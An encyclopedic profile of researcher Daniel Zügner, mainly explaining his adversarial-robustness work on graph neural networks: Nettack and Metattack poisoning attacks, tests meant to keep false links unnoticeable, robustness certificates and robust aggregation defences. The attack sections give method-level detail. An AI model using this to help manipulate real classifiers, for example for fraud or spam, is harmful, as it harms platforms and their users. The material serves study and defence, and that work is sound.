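# Daniel Zügner: from the robustness of graph neural networks to materials design at Microsoft Research

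## Education, the Munich research group and the ideas behind the work

Daniel Zügner is a machine-learning researcher who works on graph neural networks and generative models for materials. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as users joined by friendships or scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a prediction for each node from the attributes of that node and nearby nodes. Zügner is best known for a 2018 paper that showed that small, deliberate changes to a graph can make these predictions wrong. It won a best-paper award at the data-mining conference KDD. Later papers gave methods for proving that such changes would not alter particular predictions. After finishing a doctorate in 2022, he joined Microsoft Research, where he worked on MatterGen, a model that generates designs for new inorganic materials.

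### From Würzburg to Munich

Zügner earned a bachelor's degree in information systems at the University of Würzburg (2011 to 2015) and a master's in informatics at the University of Hamburg (2015 to 2017), both with distinction, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *Daniel Zügner*. Zügner's first publication, in 2015, applied data analytics to the radio tags that shops use to prevent theft.

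Zügner then did a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) under Stephan Günnemann. MultimodalAI's speaker biography *Daniel Zügner* also lists research internships at Amazon AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and at the music-streaming company Spotify. Zügner completed the doctorate in May 2022. The thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Zügner, 2022), extended the idea of adversarial attacks from images and similar data to graphs, and proposed ways of certifying predictions against changes to node attributes and graph structure.

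Günnemann had come to TUM in July 2015 to lead a research group, with funding from the German Research Foundation, and the university dates his professorship to October 2016. The group, called Data Analytics and Machine Learning, has long focused on reliability and on data whose items depend on one another. Real data are often noisy or open to manipulation, and the group wants methods that can handle this. Most machine-learning methods also assume that data points are independent, but the university's description of the group says this assumption fails for sensors, people in social networks and interacting proteins.

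Zügner's thesis topic combines those concerns, and the group had already come close to it. In 2017 Aleksandar Bojchevski, Yves Matkovic and Günnemann published a method for clustering graphs with accidentally corrupted edges. In 2018 Zügner, working with Amir Akbarnejad and Günnemann, supposed instead that somebody deliberately chooses which edges to corrupt.

The author lists on the Technical University of Munich (TUM) page on graph research show who worked on each paper. Akbarnejad co-authored the 2018 attack paper, but only Zügner and Günnemann wrote the second, in 2019. Simon Geisler led a 2020 paper on more robust ways of combining neighbours' information. He then led *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks and defences on much larger graphs, with Zügner and Bojchevski among the co-authors. The collaboration continued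 after Zügner's doctorate, and a paper on adversarial training by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) gives his affiliation as both TUM and Microsoft Research.

According to the homepage *Aleksandar Bojchevski*, Bojchevski is now a full professor of computer science at the University of Cologne and leads a group on trustworthy AI. Geisler, who was an intern at Google DeepMind in London for part of 2022, has also left the Munich group and is now listed among the Technical University of Munich's alumni.

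### NetGAN and other early work

The first paper from Zügner's Munich years, *NetGAN* (Bojchevski, Shchur and colleagues, 2018), presents a method for generating new graphs that resemble a given one without specifying in advance which properties should match. Bojchevski, Oleksandr Shchur and Zügner were equal first authors. The method starts from random walks, which are paths that hop from node to node along the edges. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial walks of 16 nodes, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other until the artificial walks look plausible. The program then generates many walks, counts how often each pair of nodes occurs in succession, and samples edges for the new graph in proportion to the counts.

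On a citation network of 2,810 machine-learning papers, the graphs NetGAN generated shared about half their edges with the original. Their best-connected paper had 233 links on average, against 240 in the original. They had 1,588 triangles (three papers all linked to one another), substantially fewer than the original's 2,814. But a graph that keeps the same share of edges and shuffles the rest has only 626, so NetGAN was doing more than copying. It worked less well on larger graphs, which need a very large number of walks to cover. Rendsburg and colleagues (2020), in *NetGAN without GAN*, later traced the method's ability to generalise to a low-rank approximation inside it, which compresses the graph into far fewer dimensions than it has nodes, rather than to the contest between two networks. They found that a simpler method built on that step alone is orders of magnitude faster.

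With Bertrand Charpentier, another of Günnemann's doctoral students, Zügner worked on predictive uncertainty, the problem of getting a model to report low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. *Posterior Network* (2020) estimates how densely the training examples of each class cluster around a new input, and treats that density as a count of the evidence for the class. If few examples are nearby, the evidence is weak and the uncertainty is high. In one test, the researchers trained models on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of clothing with unscaled pixel values. A conventional ensemble of networks scored about 38 out of 100 at detecting the clothing, and several versions of Posterior Network scored 100. A 2021 paper extended the approach to nodes in a graph.

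Two more papers from 2021 deal with time series, one of them about detecting anomalies. The other, *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting* (2021), examines models for forecasting several series that influence one another when the graph of influences is not given. These models learn the graph and the forecast together, on the reasoning that a graph is useful if it improves the forecast. These papers are a minority of Zügner's work. The CSAuthors bibliography page *Daniel Zügner* lists at least 31 publications between 2015 and 2025, and robustness on graphs is the recurring theme of his Munich years.

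### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

Most of that robustness work concerns one model and one task, node classification, which means predicting the class of every node in a graph when only a few nodes have labels. A standard example is Cora, a citation network that Kipf and Welling (2016) used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subject classes. Each paper has a list showing which of 1,433 words it contains. Kipf and Welling trained the model on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and used it to classify others.

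Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), usually has two layers:

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W1) W2)

| Symbol | Meaning | Size on Cora |
|---|---|---|
| X | Node attributes; each row records the words in one paper | 2,708 × 1,433 |
| Â | Citation links, with each paper also linked to itself, rescaled as explained below | 2,708 × 2,708 |
| W1 | First matrix of trainable weights; turns words into H hidden features | 1,433 × H |
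| σ | Activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | – |
| W2 | Second matrix of trainable weights; turns hidden features into class scores | H × 7 |
| softmax | Turns a paper's seven scores into probabilities that add up to one | – |
| Z | The output; each row holds one paper's class probabilities | 2,708 × 7 |

The matrix Â distinguishes a GCN from an ordinary neural network. It is built from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever a citation links two papers and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every paper to itself, so that its own words count too. Rescaling then changes the entry for each linked pair of papers u and v to 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are the numbers of links each paper has, including self-links.

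Suppose that paper v has two citation links, one to a paper a with no other links and one to a popular paper b with eleven links in total. Counting self-links, the degrees of v, a and b are 3, 2 and 12. In v's row of the product ÂX, the words of v get a weight of 1/3, those of a get 1/√6 (about 0.41), and those of b get 1/√36 (about 0.17). An obscure neighbour counts for more than a popular one, and in this example it also counts for more than the paper's own text.

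W1 then condenses the mixed word lists into hidden features, and σ sets negative values to zero. The second Â mixes the features of neighbours again, and W2 computes the class scores from the result. Because the mixing happens twice, the prediction for v depends on every paper within two links of it.

Training adjusts W1 and W2 so as to minimise the loss

L = −Σ ln Z(v, c_v),

where the sum runs over the labelled papers and c_v is the true class of paper v. The loss is small when the model gives the true classes high probability. Only labelled papers enter the sum, but the unlabelled ones still take part in training, since their words flow into the predictions for their labelled neighbours.

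Using the graph makes classification much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer GCN classified about 80% of nodes correctly, compared with 56% for a two-layer network that ignored the edges. Papers tend to cite others in their own field, so the words in neighbouring papers are good evidence of a paper's subject, as long as the links are genuine.

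### Margins, perturbations and attacks

The classification margin measures how close a prediction is to being wrong. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) used the logarithms of the probabilities in Z as scores. If a GCN gives a paper's true class a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, the margin is ln 0.70 − ln 0.20, or about 1.25. If the true class falls to 0.30 and the other class rises to 0.55, the margin is about −0.61. Using the plain probabilities would change the size of the margin but not its sign.

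An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the data that aims to push the margin below zero. On a citation network the attacker can add or delete words in X, or add or delete links in A. Zügner and colleagues cap the total with a perturbation budget Δ:

Σ |X − X′| + Σ |A − A′| ≤ Δ

Here X′ and A′ are the altered versions, and the second sum counts each pair of papers once. For example, a budget of five would allow three false citations and two changed words.

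Researchers had already fooled image classifiers by changing every pixel very slightly in whichever direction most harmed the prediction. A citation can't be changed slightly because it is either present or absent, so an attacker has to choose which citations to add or remove. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, which gives more than 10^30 ways to pick five pairs to alter.

The larger difference is that nodes depend on one another. A trained image classifier processes each picture separately, so an attacker must alter a picture to get it misclassified. In a GCN, changing the words of paper a can change the prediction for paper v, even if v itself is unaltered, and so can adding a link between a and a third paper. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how a model classifies another account that the fraudster does not control. They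 therefore distinguish the target, the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate.

It was not obvious in advance whether this dependence would make GNNs weaker or stronger. A prediction that draws on many nodes might be hard to shift by tampering with one of them, or the tampering might spread. Â gives some reason to worry, at least for nodes with few links. If a false citation is added from paper v to a paper x that previously had a single link, the degree of v rises to 4 and that of x to 3. In the first layer, the words of x then have a weight of 1/√12, about 0.29, which is more than the weight of v's own words, which falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

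Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data after training, when W1 and W2 are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the change comes before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered data. Evasion suits image classification, because new pictures arrive after the model is trained. In node classification as Kipf and Welling set it up, the papers to be classified are already in the graph during training. Zügner and colleagues therefore considered evasion unrealistic for this task and focused on poisoning.

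Poisoning is the harder attack to compute. To test a candidate change exactly, the attacker must retrain the model on the altered graph, because a change that harms the old model's predictions may not harm the retrained model's. This makes the problem a nested optimisation. The attacker searches for the A′ and X′ that harm the prediction most, and for each candidate the weights are those that minimise L on the altered data.

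## The 2018 attack on graph neural networks and the KDD best paper award

In a 2018 paper, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, an algorithm that looks for a few changes to a graph that will make a model misclassify one target node. They said they studied such attacks because companies are likely to use graph models on the web, where spammers add false information to social networks and fraudsters manipulate online reviews and product pages.

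In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target node, while in an influencer attack they control only other nodes, such as the target's neighbours. Zügner and colleagues gave examples of both in their conference slides. The owner of a website or account could attack directly by rewriting a page, buying followers or unfollowing untrusted users. An influencer attack might involve building a spam farm.

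### Keeping the changes inconspicuous

A budget limits the number of changes, but the researchers thought a large budget might still produce an odd-looking graph. A person can compare two pictures by eye but not two graphs with thousands of edges, so the researchers added two tests that every change has to pass.

The first concerns degrees, meaning the number of links each node has. In many real networks these roughly follow a power law: the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^(−α), so most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Nettack fits one power law to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to both sets of degrees pooled. It then calculates

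Λ = 2 l(original) + 2 l(altered) − 2 l(pooled),

where l is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a fitted curve explains the degrees. If Λ is near zero, a single power law explains both graphs about as well as two separate ones.

Nettack allows a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, which is very strict. At the usual p-value of 0.05, the two graphs would count as different only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the p-value at 0.95 instead, so the test would raise a false alarm 95% of the time when both sets of degrees came from the same power law. They reasoned that a suspicious defender would accept many false alarms to miss fewer manipulations.

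According to the Technical University of Munich's page on the paper, the formula for l in the published version has a plus sign that should be a minus, and the latest preprint and the code have had the correct sign since December 2021.

The second test concerns words. Nettack may always delete a word from a paper's list, but it may add one only if the word fits with those already there. Imagine picking one of the paper's words at random and then moving to a random word that has appeared alongside it in some abstract. The probability of landing on a candidate word i is

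p(i) = (1/|S|) Σ E_ij / d_j,

where the sum runs over the words j in the paper's list S. E_ij is 1 if i and j have ever appeared together and 0 if not, and d_j is the number of words that have appeared with j. The candidate passes if p(i) is more than half the highest possible value.

Suppose a paper's list contains only "neural", which has appeared with 50 other words, and "results", which has appeared with 1,000. A candidate word that has appeared with both scores 0.0105, the maximum, so the threshold is 0.00525. A candidate that has appeared only with "neural" scores 0.01 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "results" scores 0.0005 and fails, because appearing with a very common word adds little to the score.

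With the test, the words Nettack most often added to papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they included "david", "efforts" and "family", words that a reader might well notice.

### Choosing the changes

To avoid retraining the model for every possible change, Nettack plans the attack on a simpler stand-in model. Without the activation function σ, the two layers of a GCN collapse into one product, Â²XW, where the single matrix W replaces W1 and W2. The attacker trains this model once on the original graph and then keeps W fixed. For a target v, Nettack tries to maximise

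L = max [Â²XW](v, c) − [Â²XW](v, c_old),

where c_old is the target's original class and the maximum is over all other classes c. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so the stand-in model misclassifies the target once L is above zero.

Nettack is a greedy algorithm. It lists every change that passes the tests and that the attacker has the power to make, calculates what L would be after each one, and makes the change with the highest L. It then repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. The search is fast because the prediction for v depends only on nodes within two links, and the paper derives a formula that updates each affected entry of Â² in constant time. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best combination of changes.

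A simplified example shows why a few added links can be enough to change a prediction. The model in this example has one layer and takes a plain average in place of the GCN's weights. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. A node and its two neighbours each score +1, so the average is 1. Linking the node to one that scores −2 lowers the average to (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. A second such link lowers it to (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, which flips the prediction to class B, although the node's own attributes have not changed.

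The attack could instead have followed the gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a link can only be added or removed. When Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true change in L, the gradients often approximated it poorly and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### What the experiments found

The researchers used three graphs. Cora-ML (2,810 nodes) and Citeseer (2,110) are citation networks, and PolBlogs (1,222) consists of links between American political blogs and has no node attributes. They labelled 20% of the nodes and repeated the experiment with five random splits. In each split they chose 40 targets that the stand-in model had classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. For influencer attacks, the attacker controlled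 five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. After each attack, the researchers retrained the model on the altered graph.

The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient method, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to other classes, direct | 61% | 60% | 36% |
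| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

A direct attack defeated almost every target. On the two citation networks the gradient method did nearly as well, despite its theoretical weakness, and Nettack's clear advantage was on PolBlogs. Influencer attacks were much weaker, and on PolBlogs they had little effect. (A summary that Zügner and colleagues published in 2019 gives 64% instead of 67% for the influencer attack on Cora-ML.)

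The budget was large relative to the target's number of links. A paper with five links could receive seven false ones, so most of its neighbours would be fake. That helps explain why even random links cut accuracy on Cora-ML from 90% to 61%. Choosing the changes well cut it further, to 1%. Many attacks needed less than the full budget, since about three changes were enough on average to fool the stand-in model. Well-connected nodes were only slightly safer. Accuracy fell from 88% to 0.3% for targets with up to five links and from 100% to 5% for those with more than 100, though the budget for these well-connected targets was also more than 100 changes.

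The attacks carried over to other kinds of models. DeepWalk learns a numerical description of each node from random walks, without using labels or attributes. On Cora-ML, a direct attack reduced the share of correct predictions based on DeepWalk from 84% to 2%, according to the 2019 summary. For the Column Network, another kind of GNN, the share fell from 82% to 16%. An attacker therefore does not need to know which model the defender uses.

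The attacker also doesn't need to see the whole graph. The researchers gave Nettack only the part of Cora-ML nearest the target and then applied its changes to the full graph. Direct attacks still did substantial damage when 10% of the graph was visible, while influencer attacks required about 75% of the graph and more changes.

All three graphs were small, and a social network can have millions of nodes, so the experiments could not show whether the attack would work, or even run, on a graph of that size.

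### The award

The paper won KDD's Best Research Paper award on 20 August 2018 in London. The conference received about 1,000 submissions and accepted 107 as long papers, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Best Paper Award at KDD 2018* (2018). The news site Synced (2018) listed it with another best paper, about search ranking at Airbnb.

Zügner and colleagues described their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs with node attributes. Hanjun Dai and colleagues followed soon afterwards with a second attack, which used reinforcement learning. It did not cover poisoning, and for node classification it could only delete links.

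### Metattack: lowering accuracy across the whole graph

Nettack attacks one node at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced a method, known as Metattack, that aims to lower a model's accuracy on nodes across the whole graph. It changes only links, keeps Nettack's degree test and never removes a node's last link. The attacker knows the graph, the attributes and the labels used in training, but not the defender's model.

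Nettack kept the stand-in model's weights fixed while planning the changes, so it ignored how they would affect training. Metattack accounts for training by treating the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that a researcher normally chooses before training. Researchers already knew how to improve such settings by calculating how the final loss depends on them, and Metattack uses the same calculation to make the result worse.

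Each training step changes the weights θ according to

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L_train(θ_t, A),

where η is the learning rate. Since every step uses the adjacency matrix A, the final weights θ_T depend on A too. The effect of a link on the loss after training therefore has two parts:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T)(dθ_T/dA).

The first part is the link's direct effect on the predictions if the weights stay the same. The second is its effect through the weights the model learns. To calculate the second part, Metattack stores all 100 training steps of a stand-in model and differentiates backwards through them. The result is called a meta-gradient. Metattack adds or deletes the one link whose meta-gradient indicates the largest increase in the loss, retrains from new random weights, and repeats. The method treats links as if they could change by a tiny amount, which is the weakness Zügner and colleagues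 had found in gradients the year before. Metattack uses this approximation anyway in order to include training.

The attacker wants to raise the loss on unlabelled nodes but does not know their true classes. In the most successful version, the attacker first trains a model to guess these classes and then treats the guesses as correct.

The next table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified. The last column is for a baseline that randomly deletes links within classes and adds links between them. Unlike Metattack, this baseline has access to every node's true class.

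| Graph | No attack | Metattack, 1% of links | Metattack, 5% | Metattack, 10% | Random baseline, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 28.9 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 11.2 |

Changing 1% of links in the citation networks had almost no effect. On Cora-ML, changing 5% (about 400 links) raised the number of errors by nearly half. On Citeseer, changing 5% made the GCN less accurate than logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the words, not the links.

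The attack did most of its damage by corrupting the weights a model learns in training. Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the links in Cora-ML and compared models trained on the clean and altered graphs. The model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and still 83% accurate on the altered one. The model trained on the altered graph was only about 50% accurate, even on the clean graph. The attack therefore hardly affects a model already trained on clean data.

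Metattack needs a lot of memory because it calculates a gradient for every pair of nodes. The Metattack paper gives a limit of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics processor. A less demanding approximation ran on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, and raised the error from 13.8% to 16.4%.

### What adversarial links have in common

Zügner and his co-authors extended the Nettack paper in a journal article, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), in which they looked for patterns in the changes Nettack makes. If harmful links have something in common, a defender might be able to detect them.

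Günnemann summarises the findings in *Graph Neural Networks*. Nettack tends to link the target to nodes that have few links, lie at the edge of the graph and have different attributes from the target. It also tends to cut the target's links to well-connected nodes. The preference for nodes with few links probably arises because a GCN gives such neighbours extra weight.

The researchers then trained a model to predict from such properties how harmful a change would be, and used it to attack graphs not used in training. It often found effective changes without access to a GNN, but it was weaker than Nettack, so the patterns explain only part of the damage. Günnemann also warns that other attacks may show different patterns, and Metattack seems to be an example. About 71% of its changes on Cora-ML added links between nodes of different classes, but the random baseline makes the same kind of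 change and does far less harm. Zügner and Günnemann found only a slight preference for nodes that were far apart or had few links.

### Later uses, and the dispute over "unnoticeable"

Other researchers have adapted these attacks to new tasks. In *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), Li, Zhuang and colleagues used meta-gradients to attack a model that predicts missing links, such as which users of a social network know each other. Their attack harmed predictions more than earlier methods did on three standard datasets. Work citing *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* includes 2024 papers on spam accounts and on fake-news detection, which are close to the problems that motivated the original study.

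Two later papers criticize the claim that the changes are unnoticeable. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) argues that the idea makes little sense for poisoning, because a defender who has the original graph can train on it, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the altered graph with. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) points out that shuffling the attributes among the nodes would completely change a graph's meaning without changing any node's degree.

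Zügner and Günnemann had found that enforcing the degree test barely weakened Metattack, and concluded that attackers should therefore always enforce it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), some of Zügner's former colleagues argued that a constraint so easy to satisfy is only a weak extra defence, and they dropped it. They also objected that the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many, and that it describes the whole graph, whereas a node's class depends on its surroundings. For example, seven links added by Nettack are less than 0.1% of the links in Cora-ML, but they more than double the links of a paper that had five.

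Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, evaluated the degree test and three similar measures on Cora. They generated four times as many harmful links as they needed and kept those that each measure was least likely to register. This cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and reduced the attacks' effect by at most two percentage points. At the usual 0.05 threshold, none of the measures flagged such an attack until it had increased the number of links by more than 10%. Nettack's much stricter cut-off would flag an attack with fewer added links.

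Jo and colleagues proposed training a GNN to score how likely each link is to be false. Under their proposal, an attack is noticeable if the scores separate the false links from the real ones. Their scorer detected false links better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 comparisons.

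## Proving robustness and building defences

Nettack and Metattack can show that a prediction is vulnerable, but not that it is safe, because a better attack might succeed where they fail. Researchers working on image classifiers had already met this problem, repeatedly proposing defences that others then broke with new attacks. A robustness certificate avoids the problem by proving that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

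### Certifying predictions against changed attributes

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) gave the first certificates for GNNs in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. These cover changes to node attributes, such as the words in a paper, and assume that the attacker does not change the links. The attacker may change at most q words in any one paper and at most Q words in total. As with Nettack, only papers within two links of the target matter.

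For each rival class y, the researchers consider the worst-case margin

m(y) = min [score of the current class − score of class y],

where the minimum is over all altered attributes X′ that respect both budgets. If m(y) is above zero for every rival class, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Finding this minimum exactly is impractical because there are too many combinations of words to check. The ReLU activation function also makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the true minimum. Zügner and Günnemann therefore enlarged the set of possibilities until the problem became easy. The minimum over a larger set can't be higher than the original minimum, so if it is positive, the true worst-case margin is positive too.

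To relax the ReLU, the method first calculates the lowest value R and the highest value S that each of its inputs could take within the budgets. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU either passes the input through or outputs zero, and nothing needs relaxing. If R is negative and S is positive, the method allows the output h for an input x to be any number that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ S(x − R)/(S − R).

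Suppose that R is −1 and S is 3. For an input of 1, the real output is 1, but the relaxed network may output anything from 1 to 1.5. The narrower the range between R and S, the less the relaxed output can differ from the real one.

The method also lets a word be partly present, with any value between 0 and 1. Zügner and Günnemann proved that this relaxation does not change the optimal value, because the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution in which every word is either fully present or fully absent.

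The result is a linear program. Standard software can solve it, but solving one for every node is slow. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem in which any valid solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. So instead of solving the program, the researchers put a single default solution into the dual and check whether the bound is positive. This takes about as much computing as running the GCN once for each class. On Cora-ML, the shortcut reduced the largest Q they could certify by only about 0.5 on average.

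A negative bound does not prove that a node is vulnerable. However, the calculation also produces a specific set of word changes, which the researchers try on the real GCN. If the prediction flips, this proves that the node is not robust. Some nodes remain undecided, but never more than 30% on the three citation networks they tested.

They proved that, with ordinary training and Q = 12, about a quarter of the nodes in Cora-ML and two-thirds of those in Citeseer were vulnerable. The most robust nodes tended to have neighbours of the same predicted class and a medium number of links. If a node has few links, each neighbour has a large influence on it, and if it has many, the attacker has more papers to tamper with.

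### Training a more robust model

The lower bound depends smoothly enough on the model's weights that training can raise it. Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty to the usual loss for each node:

Σ max(0, M − b(y)),

where the sum runs over the rival classes and b(y) is the lower bound on m(y). The penalty disappears once every bound reaches M. For labelled nodes they set M to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90% for the true class against a single rival. For unlabelled nodes, the model's own prediction takes the place of the unknown class. That prediction may be wrong, so they set a less demanding target of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

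An existing method for other neural networks put the worst-case margins directly into the usual loss. That loss keeps falling as the margins grow, which can make a model overconfident, so the new penalty stops once a margin reaches M.

The table compares standard training with this method, using Q = 12.

| Graph | Nodes certified, standard training | Nodes certified, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, standard | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust |
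|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The extra robustness barely lowered accuracy on unlabelled nodes. On PubMed, accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was generalising better instead of memorising. On Citeseer, training for a much larger budget, Q = 48, lowered accuracy on the unlabelled nodes from 68% to only 66%.

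The per-node limit q was 1% of the vocabulary, or 37 words on Citeseer, so at Q = 12 the attacker could make all twelve changes in a single paper. On PubMed, which has a vocabulary of 500 words, the limit was five.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change, but not that it is correct. On Citeseer, the robust model had more certified nodes than correct predictions, so some certified predictions must have been wrong. The certificates also assume fixed weights, so they protect against evasion but not poisoning, which Zügner and colleagues had considered the more realistic threat.

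### Certifying predictions against false links

In *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (2020), Zügner and Günnemann turned to changes in the links, which are harder to handle because they alter the weights the network uses for averaging. Changing a word changes only one of the inputs to a weighted average, whereas removing a link from paper v lowers v's degree and so changes the weight of every other link v has.

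The method's guarantee covers only links that an attacker has inserted, not genuine links that an attacker has deleted. The method starts from the graph the defender sees, which may already contain false links, and assumes that removing at most q links per node and Q in total would recover the unknown clean graph. If no such removal would change the prediction, false links cannot have changed it.

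The entries of Â are a complicated function of the links, so the researchers optimise over Â directly and work out what values the budgets allow. For example, if two linked papers both have degree 6, counting self-links, the weight between them is 1/6. If q is 3, each degree could fall to 3, so the weight must lie between 0 (if the link is removed) and 1/3. The researchers also derive similar limits for whole rows of Â and for the full matrix.

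The second layer adds a further difficulty because it multiplies the hidden features, which already depend on Â, by Â again. The problem therefore contains products of unknowns. Zügner and Günnemann showed how to write it as a jointly constrained bilinear program, which minimises a sum of products x·z under constraints that involve x and z together.

They solve this with branch and bound, a technique that splits a problem into smaller regions and calculates bounds for each. Suppose x and z can both range from −1 to 1. When both are zero, their product is 0, but the standard linear relaxation allows it to be as low as −1. Splitting the range of x at zero raises the lower bound at that point to 0 in both halves. The algorithm keeps splitting and solves a linear program at each step.

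Finding the exact minimum could take indefinitely long, but a certificate requires only its sign. The algorithm stops with a proof of robustness when the lower bound rises above zero, and stops without one when the upper bound falls below zero. In the second case the node may still be robust, because the limits on Â can allow matrices that don't correspond to any real graph. According to Zügner and Günnemann's conference slides, about 80% of runs on Cora-ML ended within 50 steps.

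Branch and bound certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. According to the slides, a single link was enough to change the predicted class of up to 11% of nodes. Of the training methods the researchers compared, only the 2019 method consistently made GCNs more robust to false links, even though they had designed it to protect against changes to words.

### An exact certificate for a different class of models

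Aleksandar Bojchevski and Günnemann had already certified some models against changed links the year before. Their paper *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) considered models whose predictions depend on the graph only through personalised PageRank, which measures how much time a random walker spends at each node. The walker starts at node v and repeatedly either follows a random link, with probability α (0.85 in their experiments), or jumps back to v.

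Their main model first calculates class scores for each node from its own attributes alone. It then averages these scores, giving each node u a weight π(u) equal to the share of time the walker spends there. The margin between the current class y and a rival c is therefore

m = Σ π(u) [H(u, y) − H(u, c)],

where H holds the scores. Changing links affects only π, so there are no products of unknowns as in a two-layer GCN.

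The attacker's task is then like redirecting a walker who collects a reward at each node, to make the total as low as possible. This is a Markov decision process, a well-studied problem with efficient solutions. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary set of changed links. For each node, it calculates the walker's expected reward from there and chooses the most harmful changes allowed at that node. It repeats these two steps until its choices stay the same.

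With only a per-node budget, this method gives the exact worst-case margin, so no node is left undecided. One run for each pair of classes covers the whole graph and usually takes a few seconds. Adding a total budget makes the exact problem NP-hard, so the researchers rely on a lower bound.

Unlike the 2020 method, this one covers both added and deleted links. But it does not apply to a GCN, which has a ReLU between its two rounds of averaging. The researchers also found that they could make their own model more robust by lowering α, which keeps the walker closer to its starting node and so reduces the influence of other nodes. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%.

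### Replacing the average

A defender can use certificates to decide which predictions to trust. Zügner also worked with Simon Geisler on making predictions harder to change, by replacing the weighted average in each layer with a function less sensitive to extreme values.

Suppose a node and its neighbours have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker links the node to one with a value of −10. The mean drops from 1.0 to −1.2, while the median stays at 1.0. Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the share of the data that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean, whereas the median has a breakdown point of 0.5, the highest possible.

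Each neighbour in a GNN has a list of numbers, so there is no single obvious median. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann started from the medoid, the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. In the example, the total distance is 11.2 for a value of 1.0 and 44 for the outlier. Picking one point would make training difficult, so their Soft Medoid takes a weighted average in which distant points count for very little. It keeps the breakdown point of 0.5. It was up to 450% more robust against changed links than the other defences they tested, and up to 700% more robust where nodes had few links.

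A robust average with a breakdown point of 0.5 can still fail, because no robust average can guarantee a sensible result when most of the data come from the attacker. Nettack's budget was large enough to give a target more false neighbours than real ones.

Metattack needs too much memory for large graphs. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues introduced an attack that looks at only a random block of node pairs at a time, so the memory it needs depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible links. The attack follows the gradient for those pairs, scales the changes back to fit the budget, and replaces the least useful pairs with new random ones. At the end, it treats the remaining values as probabilities and draws the final changes from them.

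The same study introduced a defence, Soft Median, which weights neighbours by their distance from the median of the neighbourhood. This avoids comparing every pair of neighbours. The researchers also built it into PPRGo, a GNN designed for large graphs.

### The dispute over adversarial training

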